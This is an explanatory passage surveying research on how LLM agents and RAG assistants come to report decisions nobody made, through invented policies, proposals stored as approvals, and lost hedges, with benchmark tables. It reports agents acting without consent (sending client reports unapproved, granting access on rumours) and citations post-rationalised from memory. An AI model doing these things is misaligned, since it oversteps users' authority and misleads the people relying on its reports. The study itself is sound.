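The objection is weaker when the record contains more than one relevant document. Suppose the March minutes approve Vendor B and the May minutes reverse the decision. A model that memorized the approval from a press release may look for a document that agrees, find the March minutes and stop. The citation supports the sentence, but the employee does not learn about the reversal. A model that read only the March minutes would make the same mistake, so even a faithful citation can miss the reversal. But a model that starts from a fixed answer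 has less reason to weigh the documents that disagree.

Answering from memory can also cause errors when a document changes. If the firm corrects a date in the minutes, the model may repeat the old date and cite the corrected minutes, much as Qwen2.5-7B did with the Seljuk Empire. A support check run before the correction would have passed the citation, because the minutes still gave the old date. Anyone who maintains an archive needs to know whether correcting a document will also correct the answers that cite it.

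After such a correction, a good support check should catch the error, because the cited minutes now contradict the answer. The automatic checkers that Abbas and colleagues tried did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. They attribute this to the nature of post-rationalization, in which the model picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation holds for ordinary documents, but in their experiment the cited passages contained a different date from the answer. The checkers missed this contradiction, so the result reflects weak checkers at least as much as the nature of post-rationalization.

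Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should omit the citation or name its own memory as the source. Omitting the citation would reflect the answer's origin more accurately, but readers would lose a link they could use to check the claim. A label such as "from training, confirmed by document 1" would let the model keep the link. The label would be useful only if models could correctly report what influenced them, and Llama-3.1-70B did so on about a quarter of Naphade's questions.

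## How does an agent come to recall a decision nobody made?

The assistant in the Vendor B example misread an archive that other people had written. An agent with its own memory works from notes it wrote itself, which gives it more ways to arrive at the same false approval. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a paper on one such memory system, describes what an agent must do to answer a question like "what did we decide about the launch date?". The agent has to find something a person may have mentioned once, months ago, determine whether a later conversation replaced it, and cite where each version appears.

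Suppose that in March a manager discusses billing software with the company's agent. The agent says Vendor B is the cheapest and proposes treating it as the firm's choice. The manager ignores the proposal and asks for the date of the next budget meeting. In the autumn, a colleague asks the agent when and why the firm chose Vendor B. The agent replies that the manager approved Vendor B in March because of its price.

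The agent could have reached that answer in three ways. Its memory may have held nothing about the conversation, so the model made up a plausible account of it. The memory system may have stored the agent's proposal as the manager's decision, in which case the model accurately reported a false note. Or the memory may have kept the exchange word for word, and the model misreported it.

### When memory holds nothing relevant

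An agent that finds no notes about Vendor B is much like a RAG assistant with insufficient context, and may guess for the same reasons. Firms often choose vendors on price, so a plausible guess is easy to write.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects situations of this kind from existing tests of agents. It freezes each run just before an agent is likely to go wrong, so that different models can be tested on exactly the same situation. In one, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague to approve the deletion of several code repositories. During the chat, the agent received a question that its context could not answer, and it replied "1-2 weeks". If a memory system stored that reply, the invented estimate would become part of the project's history.

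In a similar case in April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One of them contacted support and received an email from "Sam", an AI bot. The email said the logouts were intentional because Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription" for security, according to the technology site eWeek. Anysphere had no such policy. The company later acknowledged the error and blamed a hallucination, the trade site CX Network reported. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* page lists cancelled subscriptions among the reported consequences. In the *Fortune* article *A customer support AI went rogue*, Goldman (2025) presented the episode as a warning to companies that hope to replace workers with automation.

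A company policy is a decision someone at the company made, so by inventing one, the bot reported a decision nobody made. The invented policy was convincing partly because it explained real logouts and came from the company's own support service, where customers would normally check. The email alone does not show what the bot had in its context. There may have been nothing about logouts, or the bot may have misread a genuine page about security, so the case is only a tentative example of this route.

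### When a proposal becomes a decision

When the extraction step condenses a conversation into notes, it can easily turn "The agent proposed Vendor B and the manager changed the subject" into "Manager prefers Vendor B". The shorter note omits who made the proposal and whether anyone accepted it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 invented scenarios, placed in histories of 18 conversations each. In one scenario, the agent accepts an invitation for the user and says it will accept future ones whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version of the history, the user agrees to make that the default. In another, the user ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The agent should accept at once if the user agreed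 to the default, and ask first if the user ignored it.

In another scenario, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport would expire. LangMem, a memory tool, stored the note "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions". When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models in the study followed the supposed preference without checking. One of them, Qwen, gave the user's preference as its reason.

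Jiajun Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time.

An agent with a false note might have acted the same way without it. For example, it might accept an invitation for a free evening even if nobody had proposed a rule. The researchers therefore compared histories in which the user ignored the assistant's proposal with histories in which the assistant never made one. Across four memory systems and four models, agents carried out the proposed action 9 to 38 percentage points more often when the history contained the ignored proposal.

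Adding the text of past proposals to an agent's memory could make it act on more of the ones the user had ignored. Qwen with the memory system Mem0 acted on 26% of ignored proposals, and on 53% when their text was added to its memory. Adding a label that showed whether the user had accepted each proposal brought the rate back down to 29%. The label helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite much less. It acted on 87% of ignored proposals without the label and 80% with it.

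Users often accept a proposal without saying so. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and gave no response to 24.3%. A memory system that never inferred consent would miss many real agreements. The scenarios avoid this difficulty by making the user's reply plainly unrelated to the proposal, but even then two human annotators chose the intended action in only 88% of cases. The four models tested were also small and cheap, and larger models may make fewer errors.

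A note can also go beyond the record by combining true facts, such as the March conversation and Vendor B's low price, into a decision. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) warn that compression can add links between facts or give an event a status that the history never established. They audited notes from two collections of agent memories. Of the notes that looked unsupported by their own citations, nearly 60% had support elsewhere in the earlier history. After this wider search, 17 to 21% of memories remained unsupported. The two figures don't add up to 100%, so the second may be a share of all the notes, not just the suspicious ones.

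Some notes have no identifiable origin. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep a file of shared expenses. The file contained a payment labelled "sandwich", but that word never appeared in the conversation and no real payment had the same payer and amount. Invented payments were less common than missing ones, but they are harder to notice in a file that looks complete.

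### How often memory systems store what nobody confirmed

The most detailed figures come from HaluMem, a benchmark that Ding Chen and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026. HaluMem checks the memory after each conversation. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested systems with questions at the end of a long series of conversations, so a wrong answer did not show which step had failed.

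The conversations are synthetic. The researchers created 20 virtual users, each with a job, health, relationships and tastes that change over time. They turned the changes into events and the events into dialogues with an assistant. The medium version has 30,073 turns of dialogue in total and about 160,000 tokens per user. The long version adds unrelated questions and mathematics problems, which bring it to about a million tokens per user. Both versions have 14,948 labelled memories and 3,467 questions. Eight people checked 700 of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the labelled items correct.

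The researchers also planted 2,648 "distractors", false but plausible statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. The agent's remark about Vendor B would be similar if the agent had said "as you decided" and the manager had not objected.

HaluMem sets three tasks. For memory extraction, the main measures are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{should}}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{N_{\text{extract}}}, \qquad \text{false memory resistance} = \frac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}$$

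Recall is the share of the expected memories that the system stored correctly. Accuracy is the average score *s*ⱼ of the stored notes, where a note scores 1 if the conversation fully supports it, 0.5 if the conversation partially supports it and 0 if it has no support. False memory resistance is the share of the *N*_D distractors that the system correctly left out. If the assistant makes ten unconfirmed remarks about a user and four end up in memory, false memory resistance is 60%.

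A weighted version of recall gives more credit for important memories and half credit for incomplete ones:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the importance of memory *i*. An F1 score combines ordinary recall with the accuracy of the notes that match an expected memory.

The second task is memory updating, where the system has to replace an old memory when the user reports a change. The third is question answering. Both use the same three rates, each of which divides a count by the total number of updates or questions:

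$$\text{correct} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \text{hallucination} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad \text{omission} = \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

An answer counts as an omission if it is incomplete or if the system claims not to know something it should have remembered. The table gives the main results on the medium version. It has no extraction scores for Zep because Zep's interface does not list the notes from a given conversation.

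| System | Recall | False memory resistance | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 55.7% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Zep | – | – | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

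False memory resistance is easy to misread on its own, because a system that stored nothing would score 100%. Memobase resisted 81% of the distractors but stored only 15% of the memories it should have. MemOS stored 74% of the expected memories, but also 55% of the distractors. The difference was larger in the long version, where Mem0's resistance rose to 88% and its recall fell to 3%, while MemOS had a recall of 82% but resisted only 29% of the distractors.

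The two columns show that most of the systems did poorly at separating the user's statements from the assistant's. Mem0 stored 43% of what it should have stored and 43% of what it should have left out. For Supermemory, the figures were 42% and 48%. Only MemOS stored true memories at a clearly higher rate than distractors. The comparison is slightly unfair to the systems because ordinary recall gives no credit for an incomplete note. Mem0's weighted recall was 65%, so it did better on the memories that mattered most.

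Memobase stored the fewest distractors but gave the most wrong answers, while MemOS stored the most distractors and gave the fewest wrong answers. This is probably because the model has to guess when the memory system lacks the true memory. The wrong-answer rates cover all the questions, including many that don't involve a distractor, so they don't show how often a false note leads to a false answer.

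Some of the questions in HaluMem resemble the colleague's question about Vendor B. There are 828 about things the conversations never mention and 769 with a false premise. The memory systems did better on both kinds than on questions that required following changes over time or combining several facts. An empty memory therefore doesn't usually lead to an invented past, at least on this kind of test. The systems might have done even better with different prompts. The researchers took the prompts from the systems' own code, and these asked for a specific answer of no more than about six words without mentioning the option of declining.

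The systems also handled updates poorly, making between 5% and 62% of the required ones correctly and omitting most of the others. For example, if a user's health had improved to "good" and then worsened to "poor", the memory might still list it as good. False updates made up about 1% or less, but Ding Chen and colleagues caution that few memories reached the updating step, because the systems had never stored the earlier version.

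GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both wrote and graded the answers, and humans checked the data but not the grades. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which came first on most measures. They also reported that MemOS resisted distractors poorly, and that result is more credible than its top rankings because it goes against the company's interest.

### Sorting errors by the step that failed

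*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors more finely. It separates wrong answers to questions that the conversation could have settled from answers to questions that it could not, where the model should have abstained. It then sorts both kinds by the step at which the error arose. The table describes these classes in plain words.

| Step | The conversation held the answer | The conversation did not hold the answer |
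|---|---|---|
| Writing | The fact never entered memory; the note lost or distorted a detail; an old note survived a correction | The note had no basis in the conversation; a weak inference became a stored fact |
| Retrieval | Search missed the right note or ranked it too low; the notes were too broad or too narrow; notes conflicted; irrelevant notes distracted the model | The notes were on topic but lacked the answer; the model stretched partial evidence |
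| Composition | The model confused the order of events, failed to combine notes, misread a note or applied it too widely | The model used parametric knowledge instead of the notes, missed the lack of evidence or invented a chain of reasoning |

A note that recorded the manager's silence as approval would be a weak inference stored as a fact. If the note was accurate and the model made up the approval from it, the error would belong under composition.

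Ha and colleagues applied the scheme to 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. GPT-5.2 assigned the detailed labels, and people agreed with 93% of those they checked. The errors traced back to writing to memory in 97.7% of cases where the conversation did not contain the answer, and to retrieval in 63.8% of cases where it did.

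By these figures, an agent that recalls something nobody established is nearly always working from a bad note. But the method assigns each error to the earliest step that failed. If a vague note about Vendor B led a careless model to report an approval, the method would count that as a writing error, even though a more careful model might have declined to answer. The 97.7% figure therefore probably understates how much the model that reads the notes contributes to these errors.

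In Ha and colleagues' own tests on HaluMem, much more accurate notes also did not bring fewer wrong answers. Their memory system, which keeps facts, events and rules of behaviour in separate stores, scored about 90% for the accuracy of its notes, compared with 60% for MemOS. Yet 16.3% of its answers were wrong, slightly more than the 15.2% for MemOS. The two systems ran on different models, so this is a loose comparison.

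### When the right record is there

A system can avoid extraction errors by keeping the original conversation, but its search may return only part of the exchange. This happened with the memory system A-Mem in a study by Jiajun Chen and colleagues. An auditing model could tell whether the user had accepted a proposal in 94% of the test pairs when it read A-Mem's stored notes, but in none of them when it read the notes that A-Mem retrieved. Short replies such as "perfect, make that the default" contain few words about the subject, so a search for the subject misses them. Similarly, a search for "Vendor B" could easily find the agent's proposal and miss the manager's question about the budget meeting.

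Giving the model the full history removed that problem, but the errors continued. In 71% of the errors with the full history, the auditing model could find the evidence that should have led to the right action. In one scenario, the assistant announced that it would send market reports to clients without approval as soon as it had drafted them. The user responded by asking about the next Warriors home game. Later, the user mentioned that a report for a client was drafted, and all four models sent it without asking. The researchers then deleted the user's reply about the Warriors and retested three of the models, which behaved exactly as before.

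Models also applied real agreements beyond their terms. In another scenario, the user accepted a proposal to switch on video for future calls, but "for calls with Leah only". Three of the four models then arranged a video call with someone else, and one of them mentioned the restriction while doing so.

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya studied such errors in a paper for ICML. They built a memory system on the open model Qwen3-32B and tested it on the 500 questions of LongMemEval, which cover facts scattered across many conversations. Three people sorted the results, with very high agreement (a multi-rater kappa of 0.91). When the system omitted an answer, it had failed to retrieve the information and said so. But it also confabulated when the correct answer was already in its context. Better retrieval can therefore reduce omissions, but it cannot correct these confabulations.

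The system answered only 24.9% of the questions correctly, so its results are weak evidence of how often stronger systems confabulate. They do show that retrieving the right record does not guarantee a correct answer.

Sometimes the model reports a fact that used to be true. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) separates this error from other failures with a series of checks. If the current fact was missing from the context, it counts as a retrieval failure. If the model made up a value when it should have abstained, it counts as a failed abstention. The paper rules out these and other explanations before concluding that the model used an outdated fact, or one from the wrong setting, despite having the right one. Probably between 30% and 60% of the 36 failures on LongMemEval were of this type. An agent making this error could report that the firm had chosen Vendor B even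 if its context included a later note reversing the choice.

Parametric knowledge can also override an agent's memory. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* found that GPT-5.5 Pro sometimes relied on its training about real places and films instead of what its memory contained about the user.

An agent can be wrong about what it did only seconds earlier. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to warn two employees, Mike and Mark, about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but the attempt failed and Mike's chat was still on the screen. The agent carried on as though it had switched, and sent Mark's message to Mike.

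### The comparison with human memory

Doctors call it "confabulation" when a patient with brain damage says something that doesn't fit their history or present situation. The patient fills a gap with a false story and believes it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for errors that a language model repeats even when the settings or wording change, and suggests that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or can't reach it. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya use it for errors a model makes even when the answer is in its context, so the two papers' figures for "confabulation" can't be compared.

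Research on how people remember the source of information offers a closer parallel to storing a proposal as a decision. Reality monitoring, a form of source monitoring, is the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination. In the framework of the psychologists Johnson and Raye, people judge this from the memory's characteristics. Memories of things they perceived tend to include more sights, sounds and setting, while memories of things they imagined include more traces of the thinking that produced them. People often mistake something they imagined for something they perceived.

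In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a standard test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some word pairs, the user supplied both words, and in others the model supplied the second. The model then had to identify where the second word had come from.

The models always recognized their own words when the question came straight after the pair. When it came only after a whole block of pairs, with no feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Guessing would have scored 50%, so they usually credited their own words to the user. One version of Gemma 3 did this for all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart and tended to name the user. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception.

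This resembles the human tendency to treat imagined things as perceived, and it is the same mistake as storing an assistant's remark as the user's. After the delay, the models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence didn't help identify errors either.

The models differ from people in several ways. People are more likely to form false memories when the words are closely related, because the second word comes to mind so easily. In the models, related words slightly reduced a different error, which was failing to copy the word the user had just given. Studies of people don't normally measure this error, but it accounted for many of the models' wrong attributions in the immediate test, though not in the delayed one.

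People also have to judge the source of a memory from whatever detail has survived. In a chat, the software labels each message as the user's or the model's, and the labels don't fade. Ranjan and colleagues used the software's default context length, so early messages could have dropped out of the context in longer runs. If they didn't, the models were misreading labels that were still in the context, which has no obvious human equivalent.

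A person who can't remember who first suggested Vendor B may have lost that detail for good. A memory system receives the speaker's name with every message, so if its note reads only "Vendor B approved", the error occurred in the extraction step, which discarded the name.

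## What happens to a false memory after it is stored?

A wrong answer about Vendor B may do no harm beyond one conversation, but a stored note that reads "Vendor B approved" can mislead everyone who later asks about billing. The agent can also act on the note, perhaps by drafting a contract or turning away another supplier. Those actions leave records, and when the agent later summarizes the records, it may write a new note that the firm has been moving to Vendor B since March.

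Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this last process error reproduction. They point out that deleting the original note does not undo it, because the records of the agent's actions remain, along with any notes based on them. Their evidence for it is an association between older and newer notes, which doesn't prove that the old note caused the new one, because a model might make the same mistake twice independently.

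The evidence that stored mistakes harm later work is firmer. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests of AgentDriver, an agent that plans a car's movements and keeps past plans as examples. The agent did worse when its memory held its own plans, including their mistakes, than when the researchers stored the correct plans instead.

A false memory can be worse than no memory. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, tested memories that kept a wrong conclusion but not the work behind it. Models tended to repeat the conclusion confidently, but they abstained when the memory was empty.

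### How "may" becomes "decided"

A false decision can also grow out of an accurate note. Consolidation, which merges and rewrites stored notes, might change a remark by an engineer called Ana like this:

1. "Ana thinks we may move to Vendor B."
2. "The team plans to move to Vendor B."
3. "The team decided to move to Vendor B."

The first rewrite changes one person to a team and a possibility to a plan. The second changes the plan to a decision. Each change looks small compared with the previous version, but the final note reports a decision that nobody made. Liu and Zhao warn about this kind of unsupported change in status.

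Later rewriting cannot repair the damage if the system has kept only the last note. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses this with a standard result from information theory:

$$I(A; Z) \le I(A; X)$$

Here *X* is the original text, *Z* is the compressed note made from it, and *A* is the answer to a later question. *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. Suppose one firm's record contains only Ana's remark, another's contains a signed decision, and both are compressed to "The team decided to move to Vendor B". No model could determine from the note alone which firm had made a decision. Rejected options and negations are especially easy to lose because the system has to select what to keep before anyone asks a question.

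Developers tune memory systems for short notes, speed and good search results, and words such as "reportedly" contribute little to any of these. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) measured how often models keep such words. The test used 60 claims, each with a qualification in brackets such as "(unconfirmed)". A model had to compress each claim, together with other notes, into a total of 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the qualification in 14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 41%. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored the claim as plain fact more often (28%) than it kept the qualification (21%), and it dropped the claim in the rest.

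These limits are much tighter than most systems would need. In an earlier version of the test, the model had only one sentence to store and lost nothing. Both models also kept the qualification about 15 percentage points more often when Kwon moved it from brackets into a labelled field.

Lost hedges may not be the main problem in an office, though. For *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon had a model extract notes from emails from the energy company Enron, then judged 94 of the notes without knowing which a checking program had flagged. Of the 29 bad notes, only two had lost a hedge, a source or a limit on the claim. The other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. In one, the model wrote that Lynn worked with Steve in logistics, when the email's sender had only asked them both whether logistics could build a report. In a separate set of conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 bad notes had lost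 a hedge, source or limit.

The figures are rough because Kwon was the only judge and gave the same label on a second reading just 70% of the time. The email result suggests that invention at the extraction step is the larger risk at first. But the model had written each note only once, so the result doesn't show what repeated consolidation would do to the accurate notes.

### How agents treat a confident note

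In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) followed such notes from the original remark to an agent's decision. The agent controlled access to a fictional company's files, which required one of four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin or owner. One employee, Alice, was only a viewer.

Kwon gave mem0 and LangMem five casual messages that mentioned Alice's promotion to admin. Both products turned all five into plain statements that didn't record who had made the claim. From a message that mentioned the promotion in passing, after a complaint about a broken coffee machine, mem0 produced "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A third store saved the messages word for word.

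The paper describes these remarks as hedged, but none of the five contains a word such as "probably" or "apparently". The speaker sounds casual but certain. The experiment therefore shows that consolidation removes the speaker's identity and informal tone, which is less serious than removing expressed doubt.

Smaller tests used real hedges. A third product, Zep, turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement for 11 of 12 invented people, but never did this with "probably". It dropped the source of an attributed claim for all 12. Zep kept the original message alongside its notes. In *FACTWASH*, mem0 received a rumor that Alice had gained admin access after a reorganization. It stored this as a promotion in "late July or early August 2026", although the message contained no date.

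Kwon then gave five models differently worded notes directly, each containing the false claim that Alice was an admin. The table shows how often the agent wrongly granted a request.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
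| Credited to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "Never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests in the test, so the differences between rows matter more than the number. Kwon concludes that the agents responded to how confident a note sounded, not to its source. The second row supports this, since only Haiku became noticeably more careful when the claim came from an unnamed user. The third row is weaker evidence because the plain statement had already led the agents to grant everything an admin could open, so an official source could hardly have raised the rate further.

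"Reportedly" had almost no effect, although it signals hearsay just as "rumor has it" does. GPT-4o mini's and Llama's explanations for granting these requests never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet's explanations mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases, but Sonnet granted the request anyway. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted far fewer requests, only 5% when the note was some form of hearsay.

Acting on an unqualified note was not unreasonable, because Kwon had told the agents to decide by clearance and the note was their only evidence of Alice's clearance. On this view, the more serious failure is the consolidation, which turned a rumour into a plain statement and left the agent no reason to hesitate.

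A note that was correct when written can also mislead an agent later. In another test, Alice was an admin but then lost the role. When the conversation included the change, mem0 and LangMem updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old notes stayed, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

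People can also plant false records in an agent's memory deliberately.

### Rewriting lessons that were right

Kwon's notes had usually been rewritten once. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after many rewrites. Their agents stored lessons about how to do a task instead of facts about the past, so the results bear on Vendor B only indirectly. The advantage of studying lessons is that the researchers could measure whether each rewrite made the agent better or worse.

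The clearest test used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them, updating its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

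People sometimes confuse the failure rate with the success rate when they quote this result. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but in the main text 54% is the share it still solved.

The researchers chose these puzzles because the model had solved them, but a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next attempt, so some decline was likely with or without the notes. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the model got a perfect score with lessons written all at once. A larger test with ten runs on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them on an average attempt without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth, because both scores are for the same set.

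To find out which part of the process did the damage, Dylan Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

| What the model did at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its old notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes but did not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

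The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the model could see its earlier notes while writing new ones, and hiding them raised accuracy by 20 points. This controlled comparison is better evidence that old notes can make new ones worse than the association Wang and colleagues found. Even the best version with written lessons scored lower than using the raw records, so the first draft of each lesson was already missing some information.

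On AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps, a method that writes lessons performed best for two of the four models, ahead of the raw records, which the paper calls episodes. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with other models and found that agents with raw records did better than agents with stored lessons in seven of nine combinations of model and task, though some of the differences were small.

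Newer models showed the same rise and fall when they had full control over their own notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, which was still above the 40% it scored without memory. So continually rewriting its notes doesn't always leave an agent worse off than having no memory.

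On a web page about *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang suggests why the notes get worse. A language model generates new text at each rewrite, then treats that text as fact in the next one. Unusual details tend to drop out first because they are the least predictable words, and the note drifts towards the model's prediction of a good lesson. In one example, GPT-5-mini was learning to recolour the largest object in a grid. Its first note mentioned "max size", but after 50 rounds the note referred only to the maximum of an unspecified "numeric attribute".

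That note became vague, while the note about Ana became too definite. Zhang's explanation could account for both changes, since "the team decided" is a more typical entry in a company's records than one engineer's passing thought. But the experiments did not test this, because they measured task success, not the accuracy of statements about the past.

### Notes that stop changing

A false note can also survive because the agent keeps writing it again. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this in old logs from Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. It had up to 15 attempts at each task and saw the task description again each time.

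The agent failed at least once, and so wrote at least one note, in 50 of the game's environments. Dixit and colleagues called an environment "frozen" if at least half of the notes after the first were near copies of an earlier one. Sixteen environments were frozen, and none of their 121 notes named the right object. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

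The mug case looks like a false belief about the task. For most of the other notes, the evidence is only indirect. A note such as "I should have opened the drawer first" could be correct even though it names no object, and a note that names the mug could still be wrong about everything else. The researchers also identified the right object from the names of the game files, not from the instructions the agent had read. A mismatch between the files and the logs could by itself produce a result of zero.

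Frozen environments took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others. This doesn't show that the notes caused the failures, because harder tasks take more attempts, which give the agent more chances to repeat itself. Dixit and colleagues therefore ran the 16 environments again with the memory erased before each attempt. The agent solved two on the first try that had previously taken seven and eight attempts, but it did not solve the other 14 within the limit of ten.

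Removing the notes helped in only two of the 16 cases. The paper also reports that none of the 16 had been solved in the original runs, which contradicts the average of 7.6 attempts. If the average is right, agents with these notes eventually solved some tasks that agents without them could not, so the notes may have done some good.

GPT-4o mini, tested on the same 16 environments, named the right object in all 142 of its notes. It still repeated itself almost as much as GPT-3.5 had, and solved only the two tasks that GPT-3.5 could solve without memory. Repetition therefore suggests that an agent has stopped learning from its notes, but it doesn't prove that the notes are false.

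### When several agents share the notes

Many companies will have several agents, which may read and write the same notes. If a sales agent, a finance agent and a legal agent all retrieve "the team decided to move to Vendor B" and repeat it in their own words, the notes will contain what look like three confirmations of one error. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how this kind of repetition can make an unsupported claim more credible until the whole group accepts it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested agents in groups for false memories and found nearly all of them highly vulnerable, especially when they had assigned roles.

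*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how false claims spread through a shared memory store. Teams of six agents received invented facts, some of them false, and wrote claims to the store over six rounds. Another agent then answered questions using only what the store contained. The study tested four models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.

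When the store held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the answering agent repeated the claim as fact in 97 to 99% of cases. This rate is less alarming than it sounds because the agent had no other source and no sign that the claim was false. When the store held nothing on the subject, the agent always abstained.

Storing a true claim beside the false one made a large difference. The agent then gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 29%. Qwen's answers included the false claim 60% of the time, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 5. The true claim helped less as false claims accumulated, and with three or more beside it, the agent gave only the false answer in 42% of cases. All of these cases came from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative source had confirmed the truth, so a correction from Ana in a chat message might help less.

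Li and colleagues also tested whether agents make matters worse by reading the store and writing back to it. When they stopped the agents from reading the store, the Claude agents proposed about a quarter as many claims, so most of what they had been writing followed from what they had read there. But the number of false claims in the store fell only from 28 to 27 across 60 runs, and for Qwen it stayed at 33. The agents had mainly been adding support to errors that came from their original sources. The store accepted every claim in these runs, so the extra support could not help a false claim get in. It might in a store that accepts claims according to how many agents support them, which the researchers did not test.

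## How does this differ from the failures of a database, a search engine or a wiki?

Companies had trouble finding out what they had decided long before they used language models. A database may lack an entry, a link may be broken, and a wiki page may describe last year's supplier. Any of these systems can fail "silently", and so can an assistant that reports an approval nobody gave, but missing or outdated information is a different problem from an invented approval.

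### Two meanings of silent failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) classifies the ways computer systems fail. In a silent failure, the system delivers no service, as when a server stops sending messages. In a content failure, the system delivers wrong information. The paper also separates signaled failures, where the system detects the problem and warns the user, from unsignaled ones.

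In ordinary speech, people use "silent failure" both for a system that delivers nothing and for one that delivers something wrong without a warning. The Vendor B answer is the second kind, an unsignaled content failure, because the assistant supplies a date, a reason and a citation without a warning. It is clearer to keep "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing, or too little, without an alarm.

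Engineers sometimes design systems to stop when something goes wrong instead of sending out erratic values. Avizienis et al. describe these as "fail-silent" systems. A missing message is usually easier to notice than a wrong number. Similar reasoning supports an assistant that abstains when the archive does not settle a question. Abstaining is also better than silence because the employee learns why there is no answer.

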